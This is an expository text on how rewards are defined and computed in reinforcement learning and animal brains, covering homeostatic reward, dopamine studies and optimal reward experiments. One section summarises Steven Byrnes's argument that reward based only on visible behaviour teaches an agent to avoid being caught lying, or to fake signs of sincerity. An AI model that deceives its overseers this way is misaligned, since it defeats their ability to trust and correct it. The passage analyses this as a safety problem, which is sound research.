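If location doesn't separate intrinsic from extrinsic reward, the information used to compute the reward might. In *What is Intrinsic Motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) reviewed the psychological theories and then classified computational models of intrinsic motivation. According to a later survey, *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms*, they classified the models by reward formula and assumed that any RL algorithm could learn from the resulting reward. Knowledge-based models reward the agent according to how well it can predict its surroundings, for example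 by rewarding improvements in its predictions. Competence-based models reward it according to what it can do. Aubret and colleagues report that, a year later, Oudeyer and Kaplan proposed that an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing pieces of information, whatever those pieces are about.

The 2004 program by Singh and colleagues is a good example. It explores a simulated playroom, and when something striking happens, such as a light coming on, it receives the intrinsic reward

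$$r^i = \tau\,[1 - P(\text{event})]$$

where $P$ is roughly the probability that the program's learned model gave to the event, and $\tau$ sets the size of the reward. If the model gave the light a 10% chance of coming on, the reward is $0.9\tau$. After practice the model might give it 95%, and the same light earns $0.05\tau$. The light matters here only as something to compare with a prediction, which is what Oudeyer and Kaplan's test requires. But the program doesn't pass the test perfectly. Its designers decided in advance that changes in light and sound were the events worth being surprised by, so what the events are about does matter a little.

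Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, accept that all reward is internal but divide it into "extrinsic internal" and "intrinsic internal". They tell the two apart by noting that reward for food never occurs in a world without food, whereas curiosity can occur anywhere. They credit the division to a 2010 paper by Singh and colleagues, who, however, argue there that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation differ only by degree.

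### Intrinsic reward and secondary reward

An older explanation of curiosity would make intrinsic reward a kind of secondary reward. In the psychologist Clark Hull's drive theory, everything an animal does serves either a few built-in drives, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, or something the animal has learned to associate with satisfying them. On this theory, a rat explores because exploring has led to food in the past, and exploring is rewarding to the rat in the way that money is rewarding to us.

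Singh and colleagues review the evidence that led most psychologists to reject this account. Under some conditions, hungry rats explore an unfamiliar place instead of eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach somewhere new. Monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. These results show that exploration can be a powerful reward, but a defender of Hull could reply that the animals might have learned a powerful habit.

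Two further findings are harder for drive theory to explain. Children begin exploring very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploration leads to food or comfort. And a secondary reward stops being rewarding unless the primary reward still follows it at least some of the time, whereas the opportunity to explore stays rewarding without this. The second finding seems stronger because it doesn't depend on what happens in the first weeks of life, when the influence of early experience is hard to rule out completely.

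Everyone in this debate agrees that exploration helps animals survive. The question is whether each animal must learn this in its own lifetime or whether evolution made exploration rewarding. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution did, so they treat intrinsic reward as primary. Barto adds that some behaviour we call intrinsically motivated could still involve learned reward. The evidence shows that intrinsic reward need not be secondary, so the two can't be equated.

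All four combinations are then possible. Food is extrinsic and primary, and money is extrinsic and secondary. The novelty of a new room is intrinsic and primary. The sight of a door that has led to new rooms is intrinsic and secondary, because it is rewarding through the novelty it predicts.

The primary–secondary distinction matches the formal boundary, unlike the intrinsic–extrinsic distinction, because secondary reward comes from the RL agent's own value estimates. Aubret and colleagues obscure this match by having the internal environment compute the secondary reward signal, which departs from the 2010 paper they cite for their version of the diagram.

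### Reward that depends on thoughts

Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of AI systems that might work like brains, divides reward functions in another way. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible behavior and the state of the world. Examples include a game score and the usual reward for training a chatbot on human feedback, where a separate program scores the chatbot's reply. Curiosity is his standard example of a reward that is not behaviorist. He hypothesizes that our innate social and moral drives are not behaviorist either, because the brain's reward system responds partly to what we are thinking.

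Byrnes's distinction concerns the inputs to reward, not the critic's location. The can-collecting robot's critic may be on board, but it registers only cans and rescues, so the robot's reward is behaviorist. The program that scores a chatbot could run on a different computer, but if it read the chatbot's internal activity as well as its replies, the reward would depend on the chatbot's thoughts.

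Byrnes draws the distinction because of a problem with lying. A behaviorist critic, which registers only outward behaviour, gives the same reward to an honest agent and to one whose lies it never catches, so in practice it punishes getting caught rather than lying. Byrnes argues that a capable agent would learn to avoid being caught. A commenter on the post objected that an agent could also learn to fake the inner signs of sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed, and replied that his pessimistic argument also applies to at least some rewards that are not behaviorist, such as curiosity. Access to an agent's thoughts may therefore help a critic, but it doesn't guarantee that the critic will reward the right ones.

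Some cases don't fit the category neatly. Hunger affects the reward from food, but it is a condition of the body, neither a thought nor a visible action. Barto usefully distinguishes the "vegetative" aspects of the internal environment, such as blood sugar, from its "informational" aspects, such as memories and beliefs. Byrnes's distinction concerns the informational aspects. Some novelty bonuses are also hard to classify using his distinction. Singh and colleagues use one that rewards an agent for doing something it hasn't done recently in the same situation. An observer could compute that bonus from the agent's visible behaviour. By contrast, the playroom program's bonus depends on what the program expected.

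### Five cases

The table applies these distinctions to five familiar examples.

| Reward | Where the signal arises | Inputs | Intrinsic or extrinsic | Primary or secondary | Depends on thoughts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, for a rat | In the rat's brain, outside its RL agent | Taste, texture, hunger | Extrinsic | Primary | Not obviously |
| Praise, for a child | In the child's brain | The words, and what the child makes of them | Usually extrinsic | Probably both | Yes, if Byrnes is right about social drives |
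| Game score, for a program | In the game or the training software | The score | Extrinsic | Primary | No |
| Curiosity bonus, for the playroom program | In the program's critic | An event and the program's prediction of it | Intrinsic | Primary | Yes |
| Money, for an adult | In the RL agent's value estimates | What the person has learned about money | Extrinsic | Secondary | Yes, but as a learned value |

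Praise is the hardest to classify as primary or secondary reward. Singh and colleagues treat a pat on the head and a word of praise alike, as outside stimuli that the internal environment turns into primary reward. This is plausible for the pat, but a child has to learn what "well done" means before the words can have much effect. The warm tone of voice might be a primary reward and the words a secondary one.

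The classifications also depend on the learner, so it makes little sense to ask whether money or a score is an internal reward without saying for whom. If an engineer trains a trading program with its profits as the reward, money is a primary reward for that program, which doesn't need to learn that money buys anything. A person who plays the same video game as the program in the table may care about the score because a friend got a higher one.

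### Whether the distinction is useless

In 2009, Singh and colleagues argued that since all rewards are internal, "the internal/external distinction is not a useful one". The inference is sound if "internal" refers to where an animal's reward signals are located. All of a rat's reward signals are inside the rat, so calling one internal doesn't distinguish it from the others.

Even if all reward is produced inside the organism, the distinction between internal and external reward may still be useful for other purposes. The inputs to an animal's reward vary a great deal. If one rat in a cage runs to the food and another ignores it, a full stomach can explain the difference, but the food can't. Machines also differ in where they compute reward, and an engineer who wants to keep a robot away from its own critic will care whether the critic is on board or somewhere the robot can't reach.

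The 2010 paper makes a narrower claim, that the line between the internal and external environments doesn't separate intrinsically from extrinsically motivated behaviour. This claim is much easier to defend, and Harlow's experiments with monkeys support it. But the distinction between the two environments is still useful. Singh and colleagues rely on it when they suggest that typical intrinsic rewards, such as reward for novelty, often depend on the internal environment because that environment stays much the same from one animal to the next while the outside world changes.

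We can learn little from the location of a reward signal alone, as electrical brain stimulation shows. When a rat presses a lever that sends a current into its brain, the reward signal arises inside the rat, just as it does when the rat eats. But the experimenter decided that pressing the lever would be rewarding, and could stop it from being rewarding by unplugging a wire.

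## How animals compute reward from their own state

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner gave rats a lever that sent electric current to an electrode in their brains. Rats with electrodes in certain parts of the brain, such as the septal area, pressed the lever repeatedly and largely stopped when the experimenters switched the current off.

The current worked as a reward without any food, so at least part of what makes food rewarding must happen in the brain. But a current excites every kind of nerve fibre near the electrode, so the experiment couldn't show which cells mattered. Researchers can now activate chosen cells with light, a method called optogenetics. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, describes a study that used this method in mice. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward learning, spiked both when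 the mice got water and when the researchers stimulated the dopamine axons there. The researchers could then use the stimulation in place of natural rewards in a learning task.

Neither experiment reveals much about the inputs to reward, because stimulation bypasses whatever normally triggers the signal. Dopamine neurons seem to carry the difference between reward and expectation, so something upstream of them probably computes how rewarding a mouthful of water was.

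### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a rule for this computation. They start from homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. The animal's internal state $H_t$ is a list of $N$ such variables, and each variable has a set point, which is its ideal level. The animal's drive is the distance of its internal state from the set points:

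$$D(H_t) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^n}$$

Here $h_{i,t}$ is the present level of variable $i$, $h_i^*$ is its set point, and $m$ and $n$ are constants that control how steeply drive rises with distance. An outcome such as a meal changes the internal state from $H_t$ to $H_{t+1}$, and the reward is the resulting drop in drive:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

Suppose an animal regulates only its energy level, which has a set point of 100, and its drive is the squared distance from that set point. A meal adds 10 units.

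| Level before | Level after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90 | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| 95 | 105 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 100 | 110 | 0 | 100 | −100 |

The same meal is a large reward for a hungry animal, no reward for one that is nearly full, and a punishment for one already at its set point. The critic therefore needs both the meal and the animal's condition as inputs to compute the reward. An RL agent that received only the reward value could not tell whether it came from a small meal when the animal was very hungry or a large meal when it was mildly hungry.

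In Bindra's formula, reward is the product of an internal state and an incentive factor. Keramati and Gutkin show that a product of this kind is a linear approximation to their own rule. The two differ most for large portions. Under their rule, a portion of $K$ units gives the animal at level 95 a reward of $10K - K^2$, which is 25 for 5 units, 0 for 10 units and −200 for 20 units. If reward were hunger times portion size, it would keep rising with the portion. Keramati and Gutkin suggest testing this difference experimentally.

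The rule also makes the animal averse to risk. At level 80, a guaranteed meal of 10 units gives a reward of 300, but a coin toss between 20 units and nothing gives an average of 200. With more than one variable, needs compete if $n > m > 1$. For example, $n = 4$ and $m = 2$ again give the squared distance when only one variable is off its set point, but if the animal is also 30 units short of water, the reward for the same meal at level 80 falls from 300 to about 79. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that needs compete in real animals, including findings that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

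One proposed site for computing reward from bodily state is the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that senses hormones related to hunger and fat. Neurons there that release orexin respond to the animal's level of deprivation and excite dopamine neurons. Some hormones also act on dopamine neurons directly. Ghrelin, which signals hunger, excites them, while leptin and insulin inhibit them. This evidence shows that signals about bodily need reach the reward system, but it doesn't show that the brain subtracts one drive from another.

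### Collecting reward and keeping the body stable

The main theoretical result is that an animal with this reward rule keeps its body stable by maximising reward. For any path of $w$ steps that ends at the set point,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{w-1} \gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{w-1} \gamma^t D(H_{t+1})$$

The first term on the right is the animal's drive at the start, which it can't change. So if $\gamma$ is less than 1, a path maximizes discounted reward exactly when it minimizes discounted drive.

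The animal in the example could get from 80 to 100 in two ways. With $\gamma = 0.9$, if it goes to 90 first, it gets rewards of 300 and then 100, for a discounted total of $300 + 0.9 \times 100 = 390$. If it lets its level drop to 70 before eating a huge meal, it gets −500 and then 900, for a discounted total of $-500 + 0.9 \times 900 = 310$. The first path gives more reward and keeps the animal closer to 100. Without discounting, both paths would total 400, and the animal would have no reason to avoid getting hungrier first. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals need to discount future reward to keep their bodies stable.

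The proof covers only paths that end at the set point, although the same algebra works for infinite paths as long as the drive stays bounded. Its result follows from a definition of reward. If a brain computes reward this way, seeking reward and protecting the body are the same objective, but experiments are needed to determine whether any brain does.

An animal that learns by trial and error has to survive long enough to learn. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the set point, knew nothing about it, and could move one unit up or down at each step. Over 1,500 steps, none strayed more than 61 units from the set point. An agent is punished for moving away, so if it comes back, it is less likely to go the same way again.

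Keramati and Gutkin treat the rule's set points and the constants $m$ and $n$ as adjusted by evolution. They also acknowledge that survival is a means to reproduction, and that a parent may sacrifice its own stability for its young. Homeostatic RL therefore explains the rule's origin in much the same way as Sutton and Barto do, but it is far more specific about the inputs.

### Objections to drive theory

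Homeostatic RL is a mathematical version of Hull's drive theory, which dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. Critics pointed out several things that the theory couldn't explain, and Keramati and Gutkin try to explain them.

Animals often act before a need arises. In a 1980 experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham, rats received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Their temperature fell sharply on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they received the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. The rats had learned to warm themselves in advance, even though this at first moves a healthy animal away from its set point. An RL agent can learn to do this because it maximises the sum of later rewards. Warming up early reduces reward slightly but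 prevents a larger loss when the alcohol takes effect.

Money was another problem for Hull's theory, because it doesn't satisfy any bodily need. But an RL agent can learn to value money as a secondary reward.

A harder problem is that food injected straight into the bloodstream isn't rewarding, although it reduces hunger. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the brain doesn't wait for digestion. It estimates the effect of food from its taste, smell and texture, and computes the reward from that estimate, $\hat{K}_t$:

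$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_t + \hat{K}_t)$$

In a 1969 experiment, McFarland trained thirsty animals to peck a green key for water, then stopped the green key from delivering it. A new yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and directly to the stomach in the other. Only the first group learned to peck the yellow key. Yet when McFarland delivered different proportions of water by the two routes, only the total amount determined when the animals stopped. So thirst depended on how much water the animals received, but reward seems to have depended on tasting it.

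Keramati and Gutkin use the same idea to explain why animals like saccharin, a sweetener with no calories. The animal overestimates what saccharin will do for it. In the worked example, the hungry animal at level 80 might mistake a sip of saccharin for a meal of 10 units. Its critic would then send a reward of 300 for that sip and another 300 for the next, while its energy level stayed at 80. This explanation keeps the formula but loses the guarantee, since the proof requires the estimate to be accurate on average. It also raises the question of why the animal doesn't learn from its mistake. Keramati and Gutkin allow that evolution may have fixed the link between sweetness and calories, in which case the animal might be unable to unlearn it.

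To explain why animals overeat very palatable food, Keramati and Gutkin also add a bonus $T$ to the reward that doesn't depend on need. With a bonus of 100, the meal in the table is worth 100 at level 95, and the animal will keep eating until its level reaches 100. They present the bonus as one possible model of eating disorders, and they cite evidence that stimulating the brain's opioid receptors makes animals eat more high-fat food. Hull's critics had argued that reward is more than a drop in drive, and adding a term for palatability makes that true of this model.

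Homeostatic RL doesn't explain why animals explore. Keramati and Gutkin say that their theory applies only to rewards with a corresponding regulatory system in the body, and that extending it to novelty and social reward remains a key challenge. A theorist could add a variable for how much novelty an animal has had recently and give it a set point, but no test measures that variable independently of the animal's behavior, as a blood test measures glucose independently of how much the animal eats. Without such a test, a theorist could explain any activity by adding a drive for it.

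Dopamine also seems to do more than register bodily needs. *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* (2023) describes mice wandering around an open space with no task, cues or outside reward. Dopamine in part of the striatum, a region that helps select actions, still rose and fell as the mice went from one brief movement to the next. Experiments that changed these fluctuations indicated that they affected how the mice combined their movements. The study fits the idea that brains reinforce some behaviour for reasons other than food or warmth, though it doesn't identify those reasons.

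### Salt that becomes attractive

Even seawater becomes rewarding to taste when an animal lacks sodium, according to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*. One of the clearest experiments on how bodily state affects motivation relies on this change.

Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) taught rats that a metal lever, briefly inserted into the cage, predicted a squirt of intensely salty water into the mouth. The rats found the salt disgusting and learned to turn away from the lever. Robinson and Berridge then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and gnawed on it, even though the salt had always tasted disgusting to them.

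The rats seem to have stored what the lever predicted and worked out afresh whether that was good. If they had stored only a bad value for the lever, they should have kept avoiding it until they tasted the salt again and found that they liked it. Keramati and Gutkin's rule shows how this fresh evaluation could happen. If the set point for sodium is 100 and a squirt adds 20, the squirt is worth −400 at level 100 and 400 at level 80. One version of the model in their article predicts the taste of an outcome and then computes the reward for the animal's present state, so it would revise the lever's value immediately.

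Earlier experiments support the same conclusion. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes rats that had learned to associate a sour or bitter taste with salt. When these rats became short of sodium, they drank the sour or bitter liquid even without salt in it, although they had never tasted salt while short of sodium.

The rats' sodium level clearly affected what they wanted, which is evidence that it is an input to their reward. Since they had no chance to learn that salt is good for a rat low on sodium, evolution probably supplied that part of the reward rule. The experiments are less informative about whether reward is formally inside or outside the agent. Either the rat's RL agent has a copy of the critic's rule, which it can use for planning, or the critic itself can respond to an outcome that the rat only expects.

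A rat's dopamine response to the taste of salt can depend on whether its body needs sodium. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), rats' dopamine neurons became less active than usual when the rats tasted salt under normal circumstances. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced peaks of activity larger than those the researchers had seen for sugar. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies Keramati and Gutkin's theory to such responses.

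However, according to the 2019 study, salt may be the only food known to switch between punishment and reward depending on the animal's bodily state. Under Keramati and Gutkin's formula, every food should do this, because any meal that takes an animal far enough past its set point has a negative reward. The evidence for the 300 in the table is therefore much better than the evidence for the −100.

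### Birds that learn a song

The critic can also use inputs that have little to do with the state of the body. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult tutor's song and then practises for weeks until his own song resembles it, without being fed for singing well. In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues tested whether zebra finches' dopamine neurons nevertheless respond to singing mistakes.

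Researchers made adult finches hear mistakes that the birds hadn't made. A computer played a 50-millisecond snippet of sound over a particular syllable about 44% of the times a bird sang it, chosen at random. The team recorded 125 neurons in 26 birds, and 17 of these neurons responded to the distortion. Their firing dropped by 75% on average after a distorted syllable and rose by 77% when a distortion could have come but didn't. The 17 included 13 of the 14 neurons that the team identified as projecting to Area X, a brain region that finches need for learning songs.

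The responses also depended on expectation, as they do with food. In ten birds, the computer distorted one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth of the time. Firing rose by 67% when the frequently distorted syllable was left undistorted, compared with 22% for the other, because an undistorted syllable was more surprising when the bird had heard more distorted ones.

To check whether the birds simply disliked the noise, Gadagkar and colleagues played recordings of distorted and undistorted song to birds that weren't singing. The same neurons responded about equally to both. So a sound was good or bad only according to whether it matched what the bird was trying to sing.

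Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, measured dopamine in Area X while six young male birds practised singing between the ages of 61 and 100 days. They played no noise, so the results cannot be explained by birds disliking noise while they sing. For each of 25 syllables, they tested whether each rendition was closer than the previous 11 to the version the bird settled on as an adult. Dopamine rose after the best tenth of renditions for 24 of the 25 syllables and fell after the worst tenth for all 25. Later the same day, the song tended to shift in the direction that had been associated with high dopamine.

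An author correction later reported that an error in converting sound files had affected 15.9% of the audio data. The team redid all the analyses and figures with the original audio and revised parts of the text, but the conclusions stayed the same.

Using the bird's own adult song as the standard has a subtler problem. If dopamine pushed the song in some direction for any reason, the song would end up there, and in hindsight dopamine would seem to have tracked quality. But Kasdin and colleagues also looked at moments when a bird was adding a feature of its tutor's syllable to its own. Renditions with the new feature came with more dopamine than renditions without it, which suggests that the standard comes from the tutor.

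A team at Duke University published similar findings on the same day. According to Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off* (2025), the team put each young male bird alone in a soundproof room where he could practise singing whenever he liked. No listener was present to approve of the song, so the signal that rewarded good practice must have come from the bird's own brain.

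Chen, Puzerey and colleagues (2019), in *Songbird Ventral Pallidum Sends Diverse Performance Error Signals to Dopaminergic Midbrain*, found that the ventral pallidum, a region that receives signals from both the hearing and the singing parts of the brain, sends information about errors to the area that contains the dopamine neurons. So the finch's critic may well be a circuit spread over several regions.

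*Correctness is its own reward* (Gong, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) presents a computer model in which a single circuit in a young bird both memorizes the tutor's song and evaluates the bird's own singing. While the bird listens to its tutor, the circuit learns to cancel the sound of the song. When the bird later sings, correct notes are cancelled too, and the activity left over from wrong notes serves as an error signal. The team used this signal to train a simple RL agent to reproduce the sound patterns of real songs. They also compared four versions of the circuit with recordings from adult finches, and the version that learned through inhibitory neurons fitted best. The model shows that such a mechanism could work, but not that finches use it.

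The origin of the reward is harder to identify for birdsong than for food. Evolution presumably gave finches the tendency to copy a song, but each finch learns its song from a tutor, so a finch with a different tutor would find different notes rewarding. We can describe this equally well as an inherited rule, "match the song in memory", with a learned input, or as a learned rule for scoring notes. Either way, a good note isn't a secondary reward in the usual sense, because the bird didn't learn to value it by finding that it predicts food.

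### Goals that people adopt

People can make something rewarding much faster than finches can. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) asked volunteers to learn by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct answer earned "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In others, the feedback was one of two abstract images that had meant nothing to the volunteers beforehand, and before each trial they saw which image was the goal.

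The 54 volunteers in the first experiment could learn from the images, but they learned better from points, even when there was only one pair of images to remember. Their performance got worse as the number of pairs in a block rose from one to four. In a second experiment, with 51 volunteers, the images were eight simple figures that varied in shape, colour and fill. People learned better when one feature identified the goals (for example, when all the goals were filled in) than when they had to consider all three. Molinaro and Collins think people first hold a goal in working memory, which uses capacity they need for learning, and then replace it with a simpler rule they can apply automatically.

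In these experiments, the reward depended on the goal the person had in mind, which no part of the body regulates. The goal came partly from the experimenter, who chose the image, and partly from the volunteer, who had to accept it for it to work as a reward.

Brain imaging by McDougle and colleagues (2022) provides some evidence that the goal image acted at least partly as a reward, and not only as information that the answer was correct, which volunteers could have used to learn the keys by reasoning. In a similar task, new images that served as goals produced reward-like signals in brain regions associated with dopamine. Activity in the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and control, seemed to influence those signals. Imaging measures blood flow and not dopamine itself, so this evidence is less direct than the recordings from finches.

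Goals may also affect the value of ordinary rewards. Getting a dollar is more satisfying when the alternative was nothing than when it was ten dollars. In a 2023 paper, Molinaro and Collins explained this with a model that combines the experimenter's reward with an internal signal for reaching one's goal. Across several datasets, their model did as well as or better than a rival model in which people rescale each reward to the range of rewards available. The results support the goal-based explanation without ruling out the other.

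In most choice experiments, people try to pick the best option, so the most rewarding option is also the one that fits their goal. In *Goal congruency dominates reward value*, Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) separated the two by sometimes asking people to pick the worst option instead. Both the choices and the brain activity depended mainly on how well an option fitted the current goal. But the researchers also found separate signals for how rewarding the options were, so someone looking for the worst dish on a menu apparently still registers which one would taste best.

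## The optimal reward problem and what its experiments found

Animals find food, warmth and new places rewarding. If evolution shaped their reward rules, why did it favour these rules over others? Reproduction is what counts in evolution, so the obvious rule would reward an animal only for having offspring.

Singh and colleagues turned this question into a mathematical problem in 2009. In the doctoral dissertation *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), Sorg then studied the same problem from the point of view of an engineer building a machine.

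### Two searches, one inside the other

The optimal reward problem scores an agent by fitness as well as reward. Fitness is a single number for the agent's whole lifetime, and the agent need not know about it. It might be the number of offspring an animal has, or the number of cans the can-collecting robot brings in before it wears out.

To set up the problem, we need an agent $A$, complete with its learning algorithm, and a set $\mathcal{R}_A$ of reward functions that the agent could use. We also need a range of environments $\mathcal{E}$, each with some probability, and a fitness function $F$. Give the agent one of the reward functions, $r_A$, and put it in a random environment $E$. It learns and acts until its lifetime ends, which produces a history $h$ of everything it observed and did. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest expected fitness:

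$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in \mathcal{R}_A}\ \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(\mathcal{E})}\ \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A), E \rangle}\{F(h)\}$$

$F(h)$ scores one lifetime. The inner expectation averages this score over the lifetimes the agent might have in one environment, which vary by chance, and the outer expectation averages over environments. The arg max picks the reward function with the highest average.

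Singh and colleagues require the set to include a fitness-based reward function, which rewards the agent exactly when its fitness goes up, for example with 1 for each birth and 0 otherwise. By definition, the optimal reward function then can't do worse on average than the fitness-based one, but this doesn't establish whether any other reward function does better.

Finding the answer takes two searches, one nested in the other. The outer search is over reward functions and runs across many lifetimes. For each reward function, a computer does the following:

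1. It draws an environment at random and resets the agent's value estimates.
2. It runs the agent for a whole lifetime, learning from that reward function.
3. It computes the fitness of that lifetime.
4. It repeats these steps many times and averages the results.

In step 2, the inner search, the agent looks for a good policy in its one environment, and whatever it learns is lost when its lifetime ends. Singh and colleagues therefore predicted that the outer search would build into the primary reward whatever is true in every environment, such as that food is good. They expected the agent's value function to capture what is true only in its own environment, such as where the food is.

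David Ackley and Michael Littman had already used a search to choose a learner's rewards in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991). According to Singh and colleagues, that earlier work evolved secondary reward functions directly and had no theoretical framework. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, adds that Ackley and Littman analysed their results only in terms of evolutionary biology.

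### Thirst in a world that counts only meals

The first experiment, called Hungry-Thirsty, takes place on a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. One randomly chosen corner has an endless supply of food and another has water, and both stay in place for the agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps. Eating ends the agent's hunger for one step and adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to its fitness, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. After a drink, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

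Singh and colleagues considered reward functions that depend only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty. This gives four combinations, each with a reward between −1 and 1, and they tried 3,240 such functions. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, thirst lowers the agent's reward by an extra 0.04 per step. Many reward functions led to more meals than the best fitness-based one, which by definition ignores thirst, and all of them penalised thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04 and fell quickly on either side. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but then it spent too little time eating.

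The bottom row looks odd because the reward for a meal is larger if thirst returns immediately afterwards. Singh and colleagues left those states out of their analysis because they are so rare. Rare states have little effect on fitness, so the search probably chose their reward values almost arbitrarily. Some values in an optimal reward function may therefore serve no purpose.

Given enough time, an agent with no reward for water could still learn that water makes eating possible. The agent uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, and these estimates eventually become accurate. Water would then become a secondary reward. But a lifetime is short, and each agent would have to learn this again. The penalty for thirst gives every agent a head start on something that is true in all of its possible environments. Each agent still has to learn where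 the water is, and agents with the best reward function learned to go back and forth between the two corners.

The experiment also showed that adding a constant to every reward can change how quickly the agent finds the best policy, even though the best policy stays the same. The fitness-based functions that gave 0 for hunger did much worse than those that gave a small negative number. The agent's value estimates start near zero, so if every hungry step gives a negative reward, the actions it has already tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, and it explores more.

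### Opening boxes that hold no food

The second experiment, Boxes, uses the same grid, but the food is in two boxes, which sit in two of the four corners. Opening a box leaves it half-open for one step, during which the agent can eat the food. After that, the box is fully open and the food escapes. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step, and a closed box always contains food.

Singh and colleagues ran this experiment in two versions. In one, the boxes contain food throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps. In the other, a crude model of childhood, the lifetime is 20,000 steps and the boxes contain no food for the first half, so nothing the agent does in that time can increase its fitness.

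They tried 54,000 reward functions, which depended on the agent's hunger and the state of each box. The table, with values from Singh and colleagues, compares the best of them with the best fitness-based function for the childhood version:

| Situation | Best, food throughout | Best, food in second half only | Best fitness-based, food in second half only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
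| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

With the best reward function for the childhood version, the agent opened boxes throughout the first 10,000 steps, although they were empty. When food appeared, it already knew the way to both boxes and started eating at close to its full rate. The agent with the fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening a box leads to food.

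Singh and colleagues describe this as the emergence of an intrinsic reward for play, though "play" may overstate it. In the childhood version, a half-open box earns the agent −0.01 and most other hungry states earn −0.05, so opening a box is rewarding only because it is penalized less than anything else the agent can do. The rewards for opening a box are above zero only when food is available throughout. Whether the agent gets a positive reward or a smaller penalty matters little for its choice between opening a box and walking past it.

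The best reward function also gives a larger reward for a meal when both boxes are open. This kept the agent running between the boxes and eating from each in turn, while agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box for it to close. Other reward functions kept both boxes open more of the time, but those agents didn't stop to eat.

### An agent that cannot see the worm

The third experiment, Foraging, uses a grid of 3 by 3 squares, in which each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the agent, a bird, eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can see a worm only when both are on the same square, so it has to search.

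This agent learns a model of its world and plans with it. The model assumes that what the bird observes now is all that matters for predicting what comes next, which is false here because a good forager would remember which corridors it had just found empty. Singh and colleagues gave the agent a reward with two parts:

$$r(s,a) = \beta_F\,\phi_F(s) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a,h)}\right)$$

The feature $\phi_F$ is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise. The count $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took action $a$ in state $s$. An action it last took in that state 2 steps ago scores 0.5 on the second part, and one it last took there 100 steps ago scores 0.99. The outer search only had to find the weights $\beta_F$ and $\beta_c$.

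| Reward | $\beta_F$ | $\beta_c$ | Mean worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| None, so the bird acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

With the fitness-based reward, the bird typically found a worm and then kept returning to the same place, because its model predicted food where it had eaten before. Acting at random was over fifty times better, because it sometimes took the bird to another corridor. With the best reward, an action the bird hadn't taken for 100 steps was worth about 0.98 and a full stomach only 0.147. The bird therefore searched the corridors systematically and ate hundreds of worms, even though its reward seemed to give more weight to novelty than to food. It still needed some reward for eating, since otherwise it would rarely have eaten the worms it found.

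### The designer's objective and the agent's reward

Sorg and colleagues ask when an engineer should give an agent a reward that differs from the engineer's own objective. The objective corresponds to fitness in evolution, and the agent learns from the reward. Most RL research uses one function for both.

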